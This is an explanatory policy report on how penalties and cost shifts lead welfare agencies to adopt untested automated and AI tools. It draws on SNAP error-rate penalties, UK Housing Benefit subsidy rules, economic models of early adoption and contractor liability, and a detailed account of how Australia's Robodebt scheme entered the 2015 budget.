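# How passing costs and penalties down to agencies and contractors leads to early adoption of AI

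## Ways of passing costs down, and what it means to adopt AI too early

Many governments pay for a public programme at one level and run it at another. For example, a national ministry may write the rules and supply most of the money, while states, local councils or contractors process the claims. A cost shift is a rule that moves spending or financial risk from the higher level of government to a lower one, to a contractor or to a claimant. One worry is that cost shifts lead institutions to adopt AI and other automated systems before anyone has shown that the systems work. According to this argument, a lower body that is handed a cost or a penalty faces a certain bill soon, so it buys automation in the hope of reducing that bill. The harm from the software's errors comes later and falls mostly on other people, so it has little influence on the decision to buy.

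SNAP, the US federal food assistance programme, is a current example. Higham (2026) reported in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* that, under a 2025 law, states with high error rates must start paying part of the cost of benefits in October 2027, unless Congress passes a deal that would postpone the payments to fiscal year 2030. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that uses AI to look for mistakes in SNAP cases, and that Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. The timing is consistent with cost-shifting leading states to adopt AI, but also with several other explanations.

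### Five channels

Costs and penalties reach the lower body in five main ways:

- Penalties for errors. British councils lose central funding for Housing Benefit, a payment towards rent, when their own mistakes pass a set limit.
- Unfunded mandates, which are duties that come without enough money to carry them out. US states must soon check more often whether people still qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.
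- Fixed budgets. Forty-nine of the fifty US states have balanced budget requirements, so a new bill has to displace something.
- Booked savings, which a government enters in a budget before anyone has tried the measure meant to produce them. Australia expected A$1.5 billion from Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, and ended with a net cost of A$565 million, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.
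- Contract liability, meaning the terms that settle who pays when a hired firm gets something wrong. A British council loses subsidy for its contractor's mistakes as if they were its own.

The British penalty rises unusually sharply at its thresholds. *Classification and recovery*, the guidance that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives to councils, sets out the schedule. Central government fully refunds overpayments caused by a council's own mistakes and delays if they total no more than 0.48% of correct payments. It refunds 40% if they total between 0.48% and 0.54%, and nothing above that. Each rate applies to the whole sum, not just to the part above the threshold. So a council with £34,475,000 in correct payments can overpay £165,480 in a year at no cost to itself. One more pound costs it about £99,000, because it now gets back only 40% of the total. Above £186,165 it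 bears the full cost, which comes out of the same budget as its other services. A threshold jump is a point like this, where a tiny change in performance causes a large change in the bill. A council just under the threshold in February has good reason to want any tool that is supposed to reduce errors by March.

"Unfunded mandate" has a narrower meaning in US law than in ordinary speech. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023) explains that the 1995 act concerns enforceable duties and mostly leaves out conditions of federal grants, since courts regard the grants as voluntary. Tighter conditions on the largest entitlement grants can count if a state lacks the power to adjust the programme in response. A state may therefore face an unfunded duty that the law doesn't count as an unfunded mandate. This section uses the ordinary sense. Analysts at e.Republic,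 a publisher for the government technology trade, also had that sense in mind when they predicted in 2025 that unfunded duties would raise demand for AI and automation. *Federal Budget Bill Could Alter State and Local IT Priorities* reported the forecast in Government Technology, a magazine e.Republic owns.

A fixed budget makes automation look better than it otherwise would. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Fiscal Federalism Shift Forces States Into Tough Choices* (2025), Jonathan Burks of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, says a state can respond to new costs passed down by the federal government by becoming radically more efficient, providing less of the service, cutting other spending or raising taxes. Only greater efficiency has no obvious loser when the decision is made, but Burks says states would have to figure out how to achieve it.

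Once a budget includes the expected savings from AI, a six-month trial creates a six-month shortfall, and the official who asks for the trial has to explain it. Contract liability can strengthen or weaken a vendor's incentive to test. A vendor that has given an indemnity, meaning it has agreed to pay for losses the agency suffers, has a reason to test its product first. Without an indemnity, the agency bears the loss, and the vendor's incentive to test is mostly its reputation.

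The cost often ends up with claimants. American households must by law repay SNAP benefits they should not have received, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In Britain, even claimants who followed the rules may have to repay. If a claimant reports a pay rise with full evidence but the council keeps paying too much because staff sickness has caused a backlog, DWP lets the council class the overpayment as a delay rather than a mistake, and the council may then reclaim it. Councils can also profit from recovery. If a claimant causes a £200 overpayment, the council can claim £80 in subsidy, recover the £200 and keep both. Other people have to disprove debts they never owed. At Robodebt's peak in 2017, the Australian government issued 20,000 debt notices a week without explaining how it had calculated them, according to the Australian Greens.

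### What makes a system immature

An agency adopts an AI system too early, while the system is still immature, if it starts using the system before it knows the error rate on the people affected, before its staff can explain the results, or before appeals against those results work. This definition does not depend on how the adoption turns out.

The error rate has to come from the agency's own caseload, because a vendor's figure from another state may not carry over to a place with more seasonal workers or more applicants writing in a second language. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has asked for this kind of evidence about the state's SNAP tool, including how it handles complicated applications and second-language speakers. The state has reported that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews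 in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake notes that the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state lacks this figure or is withholding it.

Arkansas failed the test of explanation when it used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over the algorithm, told Axios for *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. The state also had not projected how large the cuts would be, so it failed on the error rate as well.

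An appeal works when it reaches someone who can change the result in time to help. As quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, Australia's public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review, and that departments tell people on their websites when they automate decisions. A formal right to review is not enough by itself, and Axios describes people who wrongly lost benefits and went months without compensation even where they regained eligibility.

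These tests require a known error rate, though not a low one, which is arguably a standard that human caseworkers never met. An untested system could well be more accurate than the clerks it replaces. But not knowing the error rate is more harmful with software, because a faulty rule repeats in every case it applies to, as fast as the agency can send letters, whereas a clerk's misreading of a payslip affects only the cases on that clerk's desk.

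### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

The software that agencies buy under pressure comes in three types, and they fail differently.

In fixed-rule automation, people write the rules and a computer applies them. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's complaints watchdog, puts such systems, for example one that calculates a payment rate from a formula, at the traditional end of automated decision-making. Anyone who can read the rules can in principle find a mistake in them.

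Statistical risk scoring rates each case by how likely it is to contain an error or fraud, usually using features that went with errors in past cases. Staff then check the high-scoring cases most closely. British councils have done this with Housing Benefit claims since 2012, under the name risk-based verification. DWP's *Risk-based verification*, a survey from late 2012, found 30 councils using it. A high score most often led to a home visit or more document checks. Six of the 30 worked out the risk by hand, so the method does not require a computer. A score is harder for a claimant to dispute than a rule, because it gives a probability but no reason.

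Language models learn to predict the next piece of text from very large collections of writing, and can then read documents, answer questions and draft decisions. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when starting an unemployment claim, according to Axios. Language models can make false statements that read fluently, and their errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. Real products mix the types of system, as Michigan's tool does by combining AI with rule-based indicators.

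Not everyone would call all of this AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of EU law, exclude software that only executes rules written by people, but include language models and fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. Robodebt falls outside this definition because it ran on fixed rules and contained no machine learning. By contrast, *The Automated Welfare State*, a scholarly chapter on social services, treats automated decision-making as a subset of AI.

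Robodebt belongs here even though it ran on fixed rules. Passing costs down leads to early purchases when software promises quick relief and someone else bears the errors, however the software reaches its output. Robodebt's history supports this. The government had hoped to use AI and consulted Data61, a national data science body, which warned that the data might be too poor for it. The scheme went ahead anyway, using rigid business rules instead, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Inquiries and courts have also had time to examine fixed-rule systems. These systems are good evidence about why agencies hurry, but weaker evidence about how often a language model will be wrong.

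### How agencies count errors

The payment error rate in SNAP is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits paid. Suppose ten households receive a total of $5,000 in a month. One gets $100 too much because it forgot to report a raise, and another gets $100 too little because a caseworker left out a deduction. The two errors are added together rather than canceling out, so the rate is $200 over $5,000, or 4%. A household paid $40 too much would add nothing, because federal rules ignore errors of up to $58. *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), by APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, explains that each state reviews only about 1,000 cases a year and weights errors by dollars, so a few large mistakes can move a state's result. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, according to USDA (2026).

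A wrongful denial happens when a state refuses or ends a benefit for someone entitled to it. Suppose a mother qualifies for $500 a month, but the office misreads her payslip and turns her down. Because the state paid her nothing, her case doesn't count toward the payment error rate. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, notes that if a state denied every application, its error rate would be zero.

The US government does track mistakes in denials, through a separate case and procedural error rate, which was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024. This rate can overstate wrongful denials because, as USDA defines it, it also covers unclear notices, late notices and wrong procedure, so a correct refusal with a badly worded letter counts as an error. FRAC therefore goes too far when it takes rates above 50% in some states to mean that those states wrongly cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants.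 The rate can also understate wrongful denials because, as FRAC points out, an applicant who cannot get through to a caseworker for the required interview counts as properly denied.

A false positive is a correct case or honest person that a system flags as wrong. For example, a man leaves a job in March, a wage database still lists him there in May, and the software flags his accurate claim as suspicious. He loses a little time if a caseworker phones and clears it up, but otherwise the false positive becomes a wrongful denial. Even a fairly good tool produces many false positives when most cases are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain errors, and a tool catches 80 of those while wrongly flagging one in ten of the other 900. It flags 170 cases, of which 90 are correct. A report that the tool found 80 errors would be true but would omit the 90 false positives.

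### Rival explanations

When an agency faces a penalty and buys AI, the penalty may not be the cause. There are five other possible explanations for the purchase.

Agencies may be adopting AI because it has become cheaper and better. Capable language models arrived in the same few years as the US cost shift. If this is the cause, agencies that face no penalty should be buying AI at a similar rate.

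Vendors may be creating the demand. A representative of the software company SAS spent three months visiting dozens of states to discuss their "looming budget crisis" and the company's SNAP product. The vendor's influence is hard to separate from that of the cost shift, because SAS used the penalty to sell its product. Perhaps SAS spread news that states would have acted on anyway. According to the company, some states did not know how much they stood to owe.

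Political hostility to fraud could explain both the penalty and the purchase. USDA announced the 2025 error rates under a heading about making sure that "state waste comes with consequences", although most payment errors are unintentional and the rate does not measure fraud. A state government that shares this outlook might buy fraud detection even if it expected no bill.

Staff shortages give an agency a reason to automate regardless of the penalty. In APHSA's *Payment Error Rates*, published in 2023, two years before Congress passed the cost shift, states reported high turnover and months of training before a new worker could handle a case alone.

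Finally, agencies may automate when they have money to spare rather than when they are desperate. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2020) describes how, after a successful pilot, DWP began in 2020 to send councils a monthly risk score for every Housing Benefit claim, along with extra funding to review cases. The 2012 survey also fits poorly with the chain from financial pressure to early adoption. Councils worked under a common national subsidy scheme, yet only 14% used risk-based verification and 56% had no intention of starting. Financial pressure cannot be enough on its own, though it may have tipped the decision for the councils that did adopt.

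### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic theory can show whether the causal chain is logically consistent and on what assumptions, but not how often agencies follow it. Official inquiries provide the most direct evidence of motive. The Robodebt commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But governments hold inquiries after disasters, so inquiries miss agencies that faced the same pressure and waited. Court records are also biased towards failures, but they contain contracts and sworn testimony that agencies and vendors rarely publish.

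Statistical studies can compare places that faced a penalty with places that did not, which is the best way to rule out cheaper technology or nationwide concern about fraud as the reason for adopting AI. These studies are possible only where both kinds of places exist, and older penalties predate today's AI. The US cost shift involves current AI systems and has clear dates, but the same law also brings new work requirements and administrative costs, so the effects of each are hard to separate.

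The reasons officials give in surveys may be flattering ones, and surveys are poor evidence of whether a system works. Of the 30 councils using risk-based verification in 2012, 83% were satisfied with their approach, but only 53% thought it had reduced fraud and error, and 40% thought it too early to judge. Audits and trials can measure accuracy directly, but they seldom record why the agency was in a hurry.

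## Economic theory: why an agency under penalty might adopt early

A budget director could work out the case for early adoption on one sheet of paper. An agency expects to owe a penalty at the end of the year. It can start using an AI tool now, test the tool first, hire more staff, demand more paperwork from claimants, or do nothing and pay. Adopting now beats paying when

*qK* > *c* + *sH*

- *K* is the penalty the agency will owe if nothing changes.
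- *q* is the chance that the tool avoids the penalty.
- *c* is the price of the tool, including installation and training.
- *H* is the harm to claimants that the agency should expect from the untested tool, in money: wrongful denials, false debts, months spent on appeals.
- *s* is the share of that harm that the agency itself ends up paying.

*H* counts only harm beyond what staff already cause. If a tool wrongly refuses fewer people than caseworkers do, *H* is negative and early adoption is good for claimants too.

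In an invented example, a state agency faces a $20 million penalty, and a vendor offers it a tool for $2 million. Half of such tools are sound and half are faulty, and nobody yet knows which kind this one is. A sound tool has a 60% chance of avoiding the penalty and does no harm. A faulty tool never avoids the penalty and costs claimants $20 million. So *q* is 30% and *H* is $10 million. The agency must compensate claimants for a tenth of the harm. By adopting now, it expects to save $6 million in penalties and spend $3 million on the tool and compensation, for a net gain of $3 million. Claimants have an expected net loss of $9 million.

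The agency could instead require more paperwork, which is cheap, but some people who are entitled to benefits would miss a form or give up. It could hire staff, who are expensive and take months to train. It could also spend $0.5 million to test the tool on closed cases and learn whether it is sound. An agency that tests in time buys the tool only if it passes, so on average it pays half the purchase price.

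| Choice | Chance of avoiding the penalty | Expected cost | Expected harm to claimants | Agency's gain if it pays 10% of the harm | Agency's gain if it pays all of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 30% | $2m | $10m | $3m | −$6m |
| More paperwork | 15% | $0.5m | $8m | $1.7m | −$5.5m |
| Hire staff | 25% | $4m | none | $1m | $1m |
| Test, result too late | 0% | $0.5m | none | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
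| Test, result in time | 30% | $1.5m | none | $4.5m | $4.5m |

If a test of the AI would finish too late to avoid the penalty, adopting the AI now is the best option for the agency but the worst for claimants. An agency that had to pay for all the harm to claimants would hire staff instead.

Even the last column overstates the tool's value, because it counts the avoided penalty as a gain. A penalty moves money from one public budget to another. The public gains only from the errors the tool actually removes, so a penalty larger than the cost of those errors gives the agency too strong a reason to adopt the tool, whatever share of the harm the agency pays.

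### Changing one term at a time

The agency's choice in this example depends mostly on the deadline. Suppose the agency isn't sure that a test will finish before the end of the year. Testing is then better only if the chance of finishing in time is above 70%. A longer deadline also makes hiring more attractive. If two years' notice raises from 25% to 40% the chance that hiring staff will avoid the penalty, hiring is worth $4 million, more than the untested tool. The proposed delay of the SNAP payments to fiscal year 2030 would give agencies more time.

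Many penalties recur every year, which gives an agency more reason to test a tool before adopting it, but only if it looks far enough ahead. Suppose a faulty tool would stay in use unnoticed. From the second year on, an agency that tested first gains an average of $6 million a year, compared with $5 million for one that adopted untested. Testing makes up for the lost first year only in the sixth year, which a governor with a four-year term may not care about. Clowney makes the general point in *Property in Law* that politicians think in election cycles, while the benefits of a good law can take years or decades to arrive.

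The effect of the penalty's size depends on how much notice the agency has. With short notice, the agency pays any penalty below about $8.7 million, demands more paperwork between that and $11.3 million, and adopts the untested tool above $11.3 million. But each option's benefit is its chance of success multiplied by the penalty, so a larger penalty favours the option most likely to work. With two years' notice that option is hiring, which becomes the best choice once the penalty passes $25 million. A large penalty with long notice could therefore produce more caution than a moderate one with short notice.

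Threshold jumps affect adoption through *q*. An agency whose errors are slightly above a threshold needs only a small improvement to save a large sum, so even a mediocre tool has a good chance of paying off. An agency far above the threshold would need a very good tool.

An agency becomes more careful when it pays for a larger share of the harm. In the example, that share has to rise a long way, to more than 30%, before the agency prefers hiring to the untested tool. An agency that cares about claimants for their own sake behaves as if its share were higher than the share it actually pays for.

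### The value of waiting

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. It is worth money because the holder can wait for news before deciding. Economists think about decisions that are hard to undo in the same way, because acting now gives up the chance to act later with better information. In the example, an agency that pays for all the harm is $10.5 million better off testing first than adopting now, provided the test finishes in time. An agency that pays for a tenth of the harm is only $1.5 million better off. Most of the value of waiting goes to the claimants, who don't make the decision.

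Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a formal version for a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A sector should switch when its extra output today exceeds

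*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the value lost by being stuck)

where *μ* is the current belief that there will be a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

In their illustration *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster begins at only half a percent. The best path still takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, because the two technologies start out equally good and the losses from being stuck last forever. If the new technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. This result depends on damages being large, and when they are small, faster improvement speeds up the best path.

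Private firms in the model adopt faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. The fraction they bear corresponds to the agency's *s*. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms may adopt in the wrong order, since the sectors where adoption could do the public most harm are not necessarily those where firms have most to lose. If this applies to welfare offices, they might first automate the programmes whose claimants are least able to sue.

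The model fits a county benefits office poorly, however, because it concerns economy-wide disasters and assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have switched. The two economists acknowledge that early use may teach people things, which could justify trying a technology in a few places first. Gans goes much further in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, arguing that if regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use, it is generally better to adopt faster so that the harms come to light sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible.

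Using AI in benefits work probably does not reveal the harms it causes. A sample review may catch an overpayment, but people who are wrongly refused benefits often give up, so an agency could use a faulty tool for years and learn little. Adoption is also only partly reversible, because an agency can switch the software off in an afternoon and send back pay but cannot undo an eviction. An agency can test the software on closed cases without harming anyone, but those tests can't show how claimants will react to a new letter or a chatbot. Learning that requires some live use, which a small pilot would provide.

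### Effort goes where the measurement is

So far *q* and *H* have been unrelated, as if the tool's success with the penalty had nothing to do with the harm it caused. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a reason to doubt that. Its model has a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result, and the burden of working depends on the total attention that the tasks take. The worker gives the next hour to whichever task pays more for it. A task that the employer can't measure pays nothing, so raising the rate for a measured task draws hours away from the unmeasured one.

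Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking to drill what the tests covered. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students the answers to a statewide test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on the tasks that compete with it. Sometimes a flat wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the job well.

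The SNAP payment error rate does not count wrongful refusals. Suppose 100 applicants have confusing wage records, and 80 of them are entitled to $200 a month and 20 to nothing. An office that approves them all pays out $4,000 a month in error, all of which counts. If it refuses them all, none of its errors count, but 80 people lose a total of $16,000 a month. A penalty on payment errors alone therefore favours any tool that steers doubtful cases towards refusal. Such a tool avoids the penalty by harming claimants, so *q* and *H* rise together.

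This argument assumes that attention is limited, which is about right for an agency with a fixed budget. It is less clear that automation makes the problem worse, because software that checked wages reliably would leave caseworkers more time for the interviews and phone calls that nobody scores. Many caseworkers presumably want to get denials right whether or not anyone measures them. The theory gives a reason to look at wrongful denials whenever payment errors fall, but it doesn't predict how many there will be.

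### Contractors who owe less than the harm

Agencies often buy these tools from contractors, and a contractor's incentives depend on what it would have to pay if the tool failed. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. A party that could pay everything would choose the level of care *x* that minimises

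*x* + *p*(*x*) × *loss*

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises. Leaving aside aversion to risk, a party with too little money puts its own assets in place of the loss. So it takes too little care, and it also takes on risky activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full.

A cap on liability has much the same effect, even if the contractor is rich. Suppose a tool's failure would do $50 million of harm, the contract caps the contractor's liability at $5 million, and a $1.2 million test would cut the chance of failure from 30% to 10%. With full liability, the test would save the contractor $10 million in expected payments. With the cap, it would save only $1 million, which is less than the test costs, so the contractor skips it.

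The agency could insist on the test, and would if it had to pay the other $45 million. But if it pays only a tenth of that, the test saves it $0.9 million, which is also less than the test's $1.2 million cost. Together they would save $1.9 million, so both could gain by splitting the cost. Each has reason to hope the other will pay, though, and a deadline leaves little time to negotiate.

Shavell found that the type of liability matters as well as the amount. Under strict liability, a party pays whenever it causes harm, so taking care only makes payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so taking care removes the liability entirely. If the contract treated the test as proper care, the capped vendor would test, because doing so would save it $1.5 million in expected payments. Insurance is a less reliable answer. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum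 asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that compulsory cover tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a party is, and dilutes them when insurers cannot.

More liability may also keep some vendors from selling to benefits offices. Gans (2024) cites evidence that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Patents measure invention rather than safe use, so the drop doesn't show that liability would keep good software out of those offices.

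### The case that pressure corrects a real fault

These arguments all imply that agencies under penalty will adopt too quickly. In older theory, lower governments adopt too slowly, so a penalty could do some good.

The usual reference is Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), which challenges the popular idea that American states are laboratories of democracy. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) summarises its conclusion that local governments on their own are unlikely to produce much efficient innovation, because of risk aversion, free riding and other problems. Among later writers, Kotsogiannis and Schwager (2004), in *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems*, read it as an argument about political risk. Clowney draws on it to argue that a state that tries something new bears the cost of failure alone, while its neighbours can copy a success cheaply.

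In *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, Strumpf (2002) models the copying argument mathematically. Two regions each choose between a familiar policy with a known payoff and an experimental one with an unknown payoff. The payoffs in the two regions are related, so a region that experiments in the first period gives its neighbour useful information. Since neither region counts the neighbour's benefit, the two together usually experiment too little. States do copy each other, and Strumpf repeats the story that ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typing errors.

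The same could happen with AI. Suppose a proper trial of a benefits tool costs $3 million, and the result would be worth $1 million to each of ten states. No state will pay for the trial alone, although the ten together would come out $7 million ahead. If a penalty makes the result worth $4 million to one of them, that state will pay for the trial.

Donahue's *Dynamics of Diffusion* gives another reason agencies are slow to adopt. Its example is a voice-mail system that would replace 500 receptionists and save $10 million a year. A company with a single owner would have strong reasons to install it. At the Social Security Administration, the US federal pensions agency, the saving comes to about three cents per American, so no citizen is likely to campaign for it. The receptionists, their building's landlord and advocates for elderly callers all have reasons to object. A penalty changes this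 balance by turning a saving that nobody notices into a bill that one official has to deal with. It also makes it easier to override the advocates, who may be the only people raising *H*.

Governments may well be as slow as these writers think, but a penalty corrects only part of the problem. The copying argument assumes that a failed experiment harms the government that tried it. When a benefits tool fails, most of the harm falls on claimants, so fear of failure restrains governments less. Free riding makes information scarce. A state that buys a tool without measuring its results increases the use of AI but gives its neighbours nothing to learn from, so it can experiment too little and still adopt too early.

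A national penalty also applies to every state at once. If a few states go first, the others can wait and see the results, but twenty states that buy the same product in the same year to meet the same deadline can't learn from one another in time. In Kotsogiannis and Schwager's model, results carry over perfectly from one state to the other, so a second experiment adds no information, and a president choosing policy for both states would never run two. Real caseloads differ, so a second or third trial would be worth running, but a twentieth probably wouldn't be.

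States do not always wait for others to experiment. Kotsogiannis and Schwager show that governors who hope to become president may experiment to prove their ability to voters, and that this can produce more innovation than a single national government would. They show only that this is possible, because they select an equilibrium in which it happens. Strumpf finds that free riding weakens when regions differ a lot. Steven Callander, who studies the problem, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that states can also choose experiments their neighbours won't want to copy. A central government can also run trials itself. Wiseman and Owen describe how the US Department of Agriculture built research stations in remote rural areas to test ways of conserving soil and show them to farmers.

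### Need or spare money

Some organisation theorists think that innovation comes from slack, meaning money and staff time beyond what an organisation needs for its daily work, because trying something new takes people who aren't busy. Wiseman and Owen similarly list resources among the federal government's main advantages as an experimenter. They also cite Berry and Berry's research on state lotteries, which includes a state's financial health among the influences on adoption. But lotteries bring in money, so they are a poor guide to the adoption of software, which costs money up front.

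The inequality at the start assumes that the agency can fund any worthwhile option. An agency with a fixed budget and only $1 million to spare can't buy the $2 million tool or hire $4 million worth of staff, but it can still send out more forms. So severe pressure on a poor agency might produce more paperwork rather than more AI, unless a vendor offers to take its fee out of the savings. An agency with $5 million to spare can afford to test the tool, and may do so even without a penalty. Britain's national rollout of Housing Benefit risk scores, which followed a pilot and came with extra funding, looks more like this second case.

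### What would count against the theory

The arguments above lead to predictions that evidence could refute.

- Agencies close to a penalty threshold should adopt sooner than agencies far from one. If distance from the threshold makes no difference, the penalty is probably not driving the purchases.
- Agencies with longer notice should test more. This includes agencies with a hold-harmless period, a time after a rule change during which errors carry no penalty. If they buy untested tools just as often, the deadline matters less than the example suggests.
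- Where a penalty covers payment errors alone, wrongful denials should rise as payment errors fall. A fall in both would count against the multitask argument and in favour of the tools.
- Testing should be more common where the vendor or the agency pays for more of the harm. If vendors with uncapped liability test no more than vendors with low caps, reputation or professional habit must matter more than money.
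- Among agencies facing similar penalties, those with tight budgets should be more likely to use tools before testing them. If well-funded agencies are the early adopters whether or not they face a penalty, slack is the better explanation.

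## The Australian inquiries into Robodebt

Of the five channels, Robodebt is mainly evidence about booked savings. Two inquiries have used the documents to trace how the scheme's savings got into Australia's 2015 budget. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, covered the whole scheme. Tasmanian Times reprinted its overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a chapter-by-chapter summary by the Attorney-General's Department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) covers only whether six people whom the royal commission had referred to it acted corruptly.

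The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised and ran Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law ties these benefits to what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little or nothing. The tax office recorded the total each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

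Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the method averages to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. Her false debt is A$5,850, and Human Services could add a 10% penalty, bringing it to A$6,435.

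Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Officials had used it occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other evidence. It goes wrong for people whose work comes and goes, and many people on benefits are in that position. (Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar kind of averaging at around the same time.)

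Human Services had reason to know this from the start. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% of them differed. Averaging rarely gave the right figure, though some differences may have been only a few dollars, so 95% isn't the rate of false debts. The department went ahead anyway, which was worse than doing so with no evidence.

It later reported a more flattering figure, that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once it finished the review. Critics called the other 20%, where the review found no debt, an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80% would have included people like the woman in the example, who owed nothing but might not have been able to prove it.

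### From a staff idea to a line in the budget

The idea came from the branch of Human Services that checked whether people had declared their income correctly. Its staff reviewed the 20,000 or so files a year with the largest discrepancies and did not review hundreds of thousands of others. By 2014 the branch was under growing pressure to do more. In June it proposed using averaged tax data on a much larger scale. It told its superiors that the law allowed this, having misread a section that permits averaging only in particular circumstances. The royal commission found no evidence that the two officials behind the idea knew then that it was unlawful.

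Lawyers at Social Services advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated this way might not be consistent with the law, and the department's policy staff warned that the amount might be wrong. In January 2015 one of its officials again advised strongly against the proposal.

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and told an interviewer in January that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The royal commission found that by 22 January he had made clear to the public, and to senior officials in both departments, that he meant to find savings in his portfolio. The next day Human Services sent Social Services a draft brief for him. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had removed every mention of averaging and of the need to change the law. Social Services restored the need for legislation in softer language, but a reader could not easily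 have told that averaging was the reason for it.

The finished brief, an executive minute, went to ministers on 12 February 2015. It proposed examining 866,857 cases from three financial years, for gross savings of A$1.2 billion. According to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, the minute treated tax data, previously only a reason to look further, as the main evidence of what people had earned, and required recipients to prove the record wrong. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work together on the changes to law and policy.

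Within two weeks the legal objection had disappeared from the budget proposal. A draft dated 3 March mentioned neither averaging nor legal risk, and included an assurance that no legislation was necessary. The version that went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee also stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Yet the plan still covered 866,857 cases, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The royal commission concluded from these figures that nobody closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed averaging.

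The committee approved the measure on 25 March, 41 days after the minute. In the May budget, the government expected the package containing the measure to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives the package's target as A$1.5 billion.

No single person promised the savings. Staff at Human Services estimated them, Morrison put the proposal to his colleagues, and the government wrote them into its budget. The estimate was weak because it treated old discrepancies as uncollected debts, although staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year and had probably found most of the money. The designers did not think the measure was ready, but according to the royal commission, the pressure to find savings for the 2015 budget brought it forward.

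The officials had no easy way to meet the lawyers' objection. Without averaging there would be few savings, and to make it lawful Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme expected that this would have met strong opposition. It later recommended that legal advice like this go to Cabinet with the proposal.

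### Warnings after the budget

Human Services tested part of the scheme in May and June 2015, when it ran a manual version on 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them, far more than the budget estimate had assumed. Under Robodebt, the system averaged the income of anyone who did not answer, so the pilot implied that most debts would rest on averaging alone. Staff drafted a brief about the results for the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, but in November an email reported that Withnell had decided not to send it to her. The royal commission could not establish why. Campbell may have preferred to hear the results in person, or her staff may have been afraid to give her bad news.

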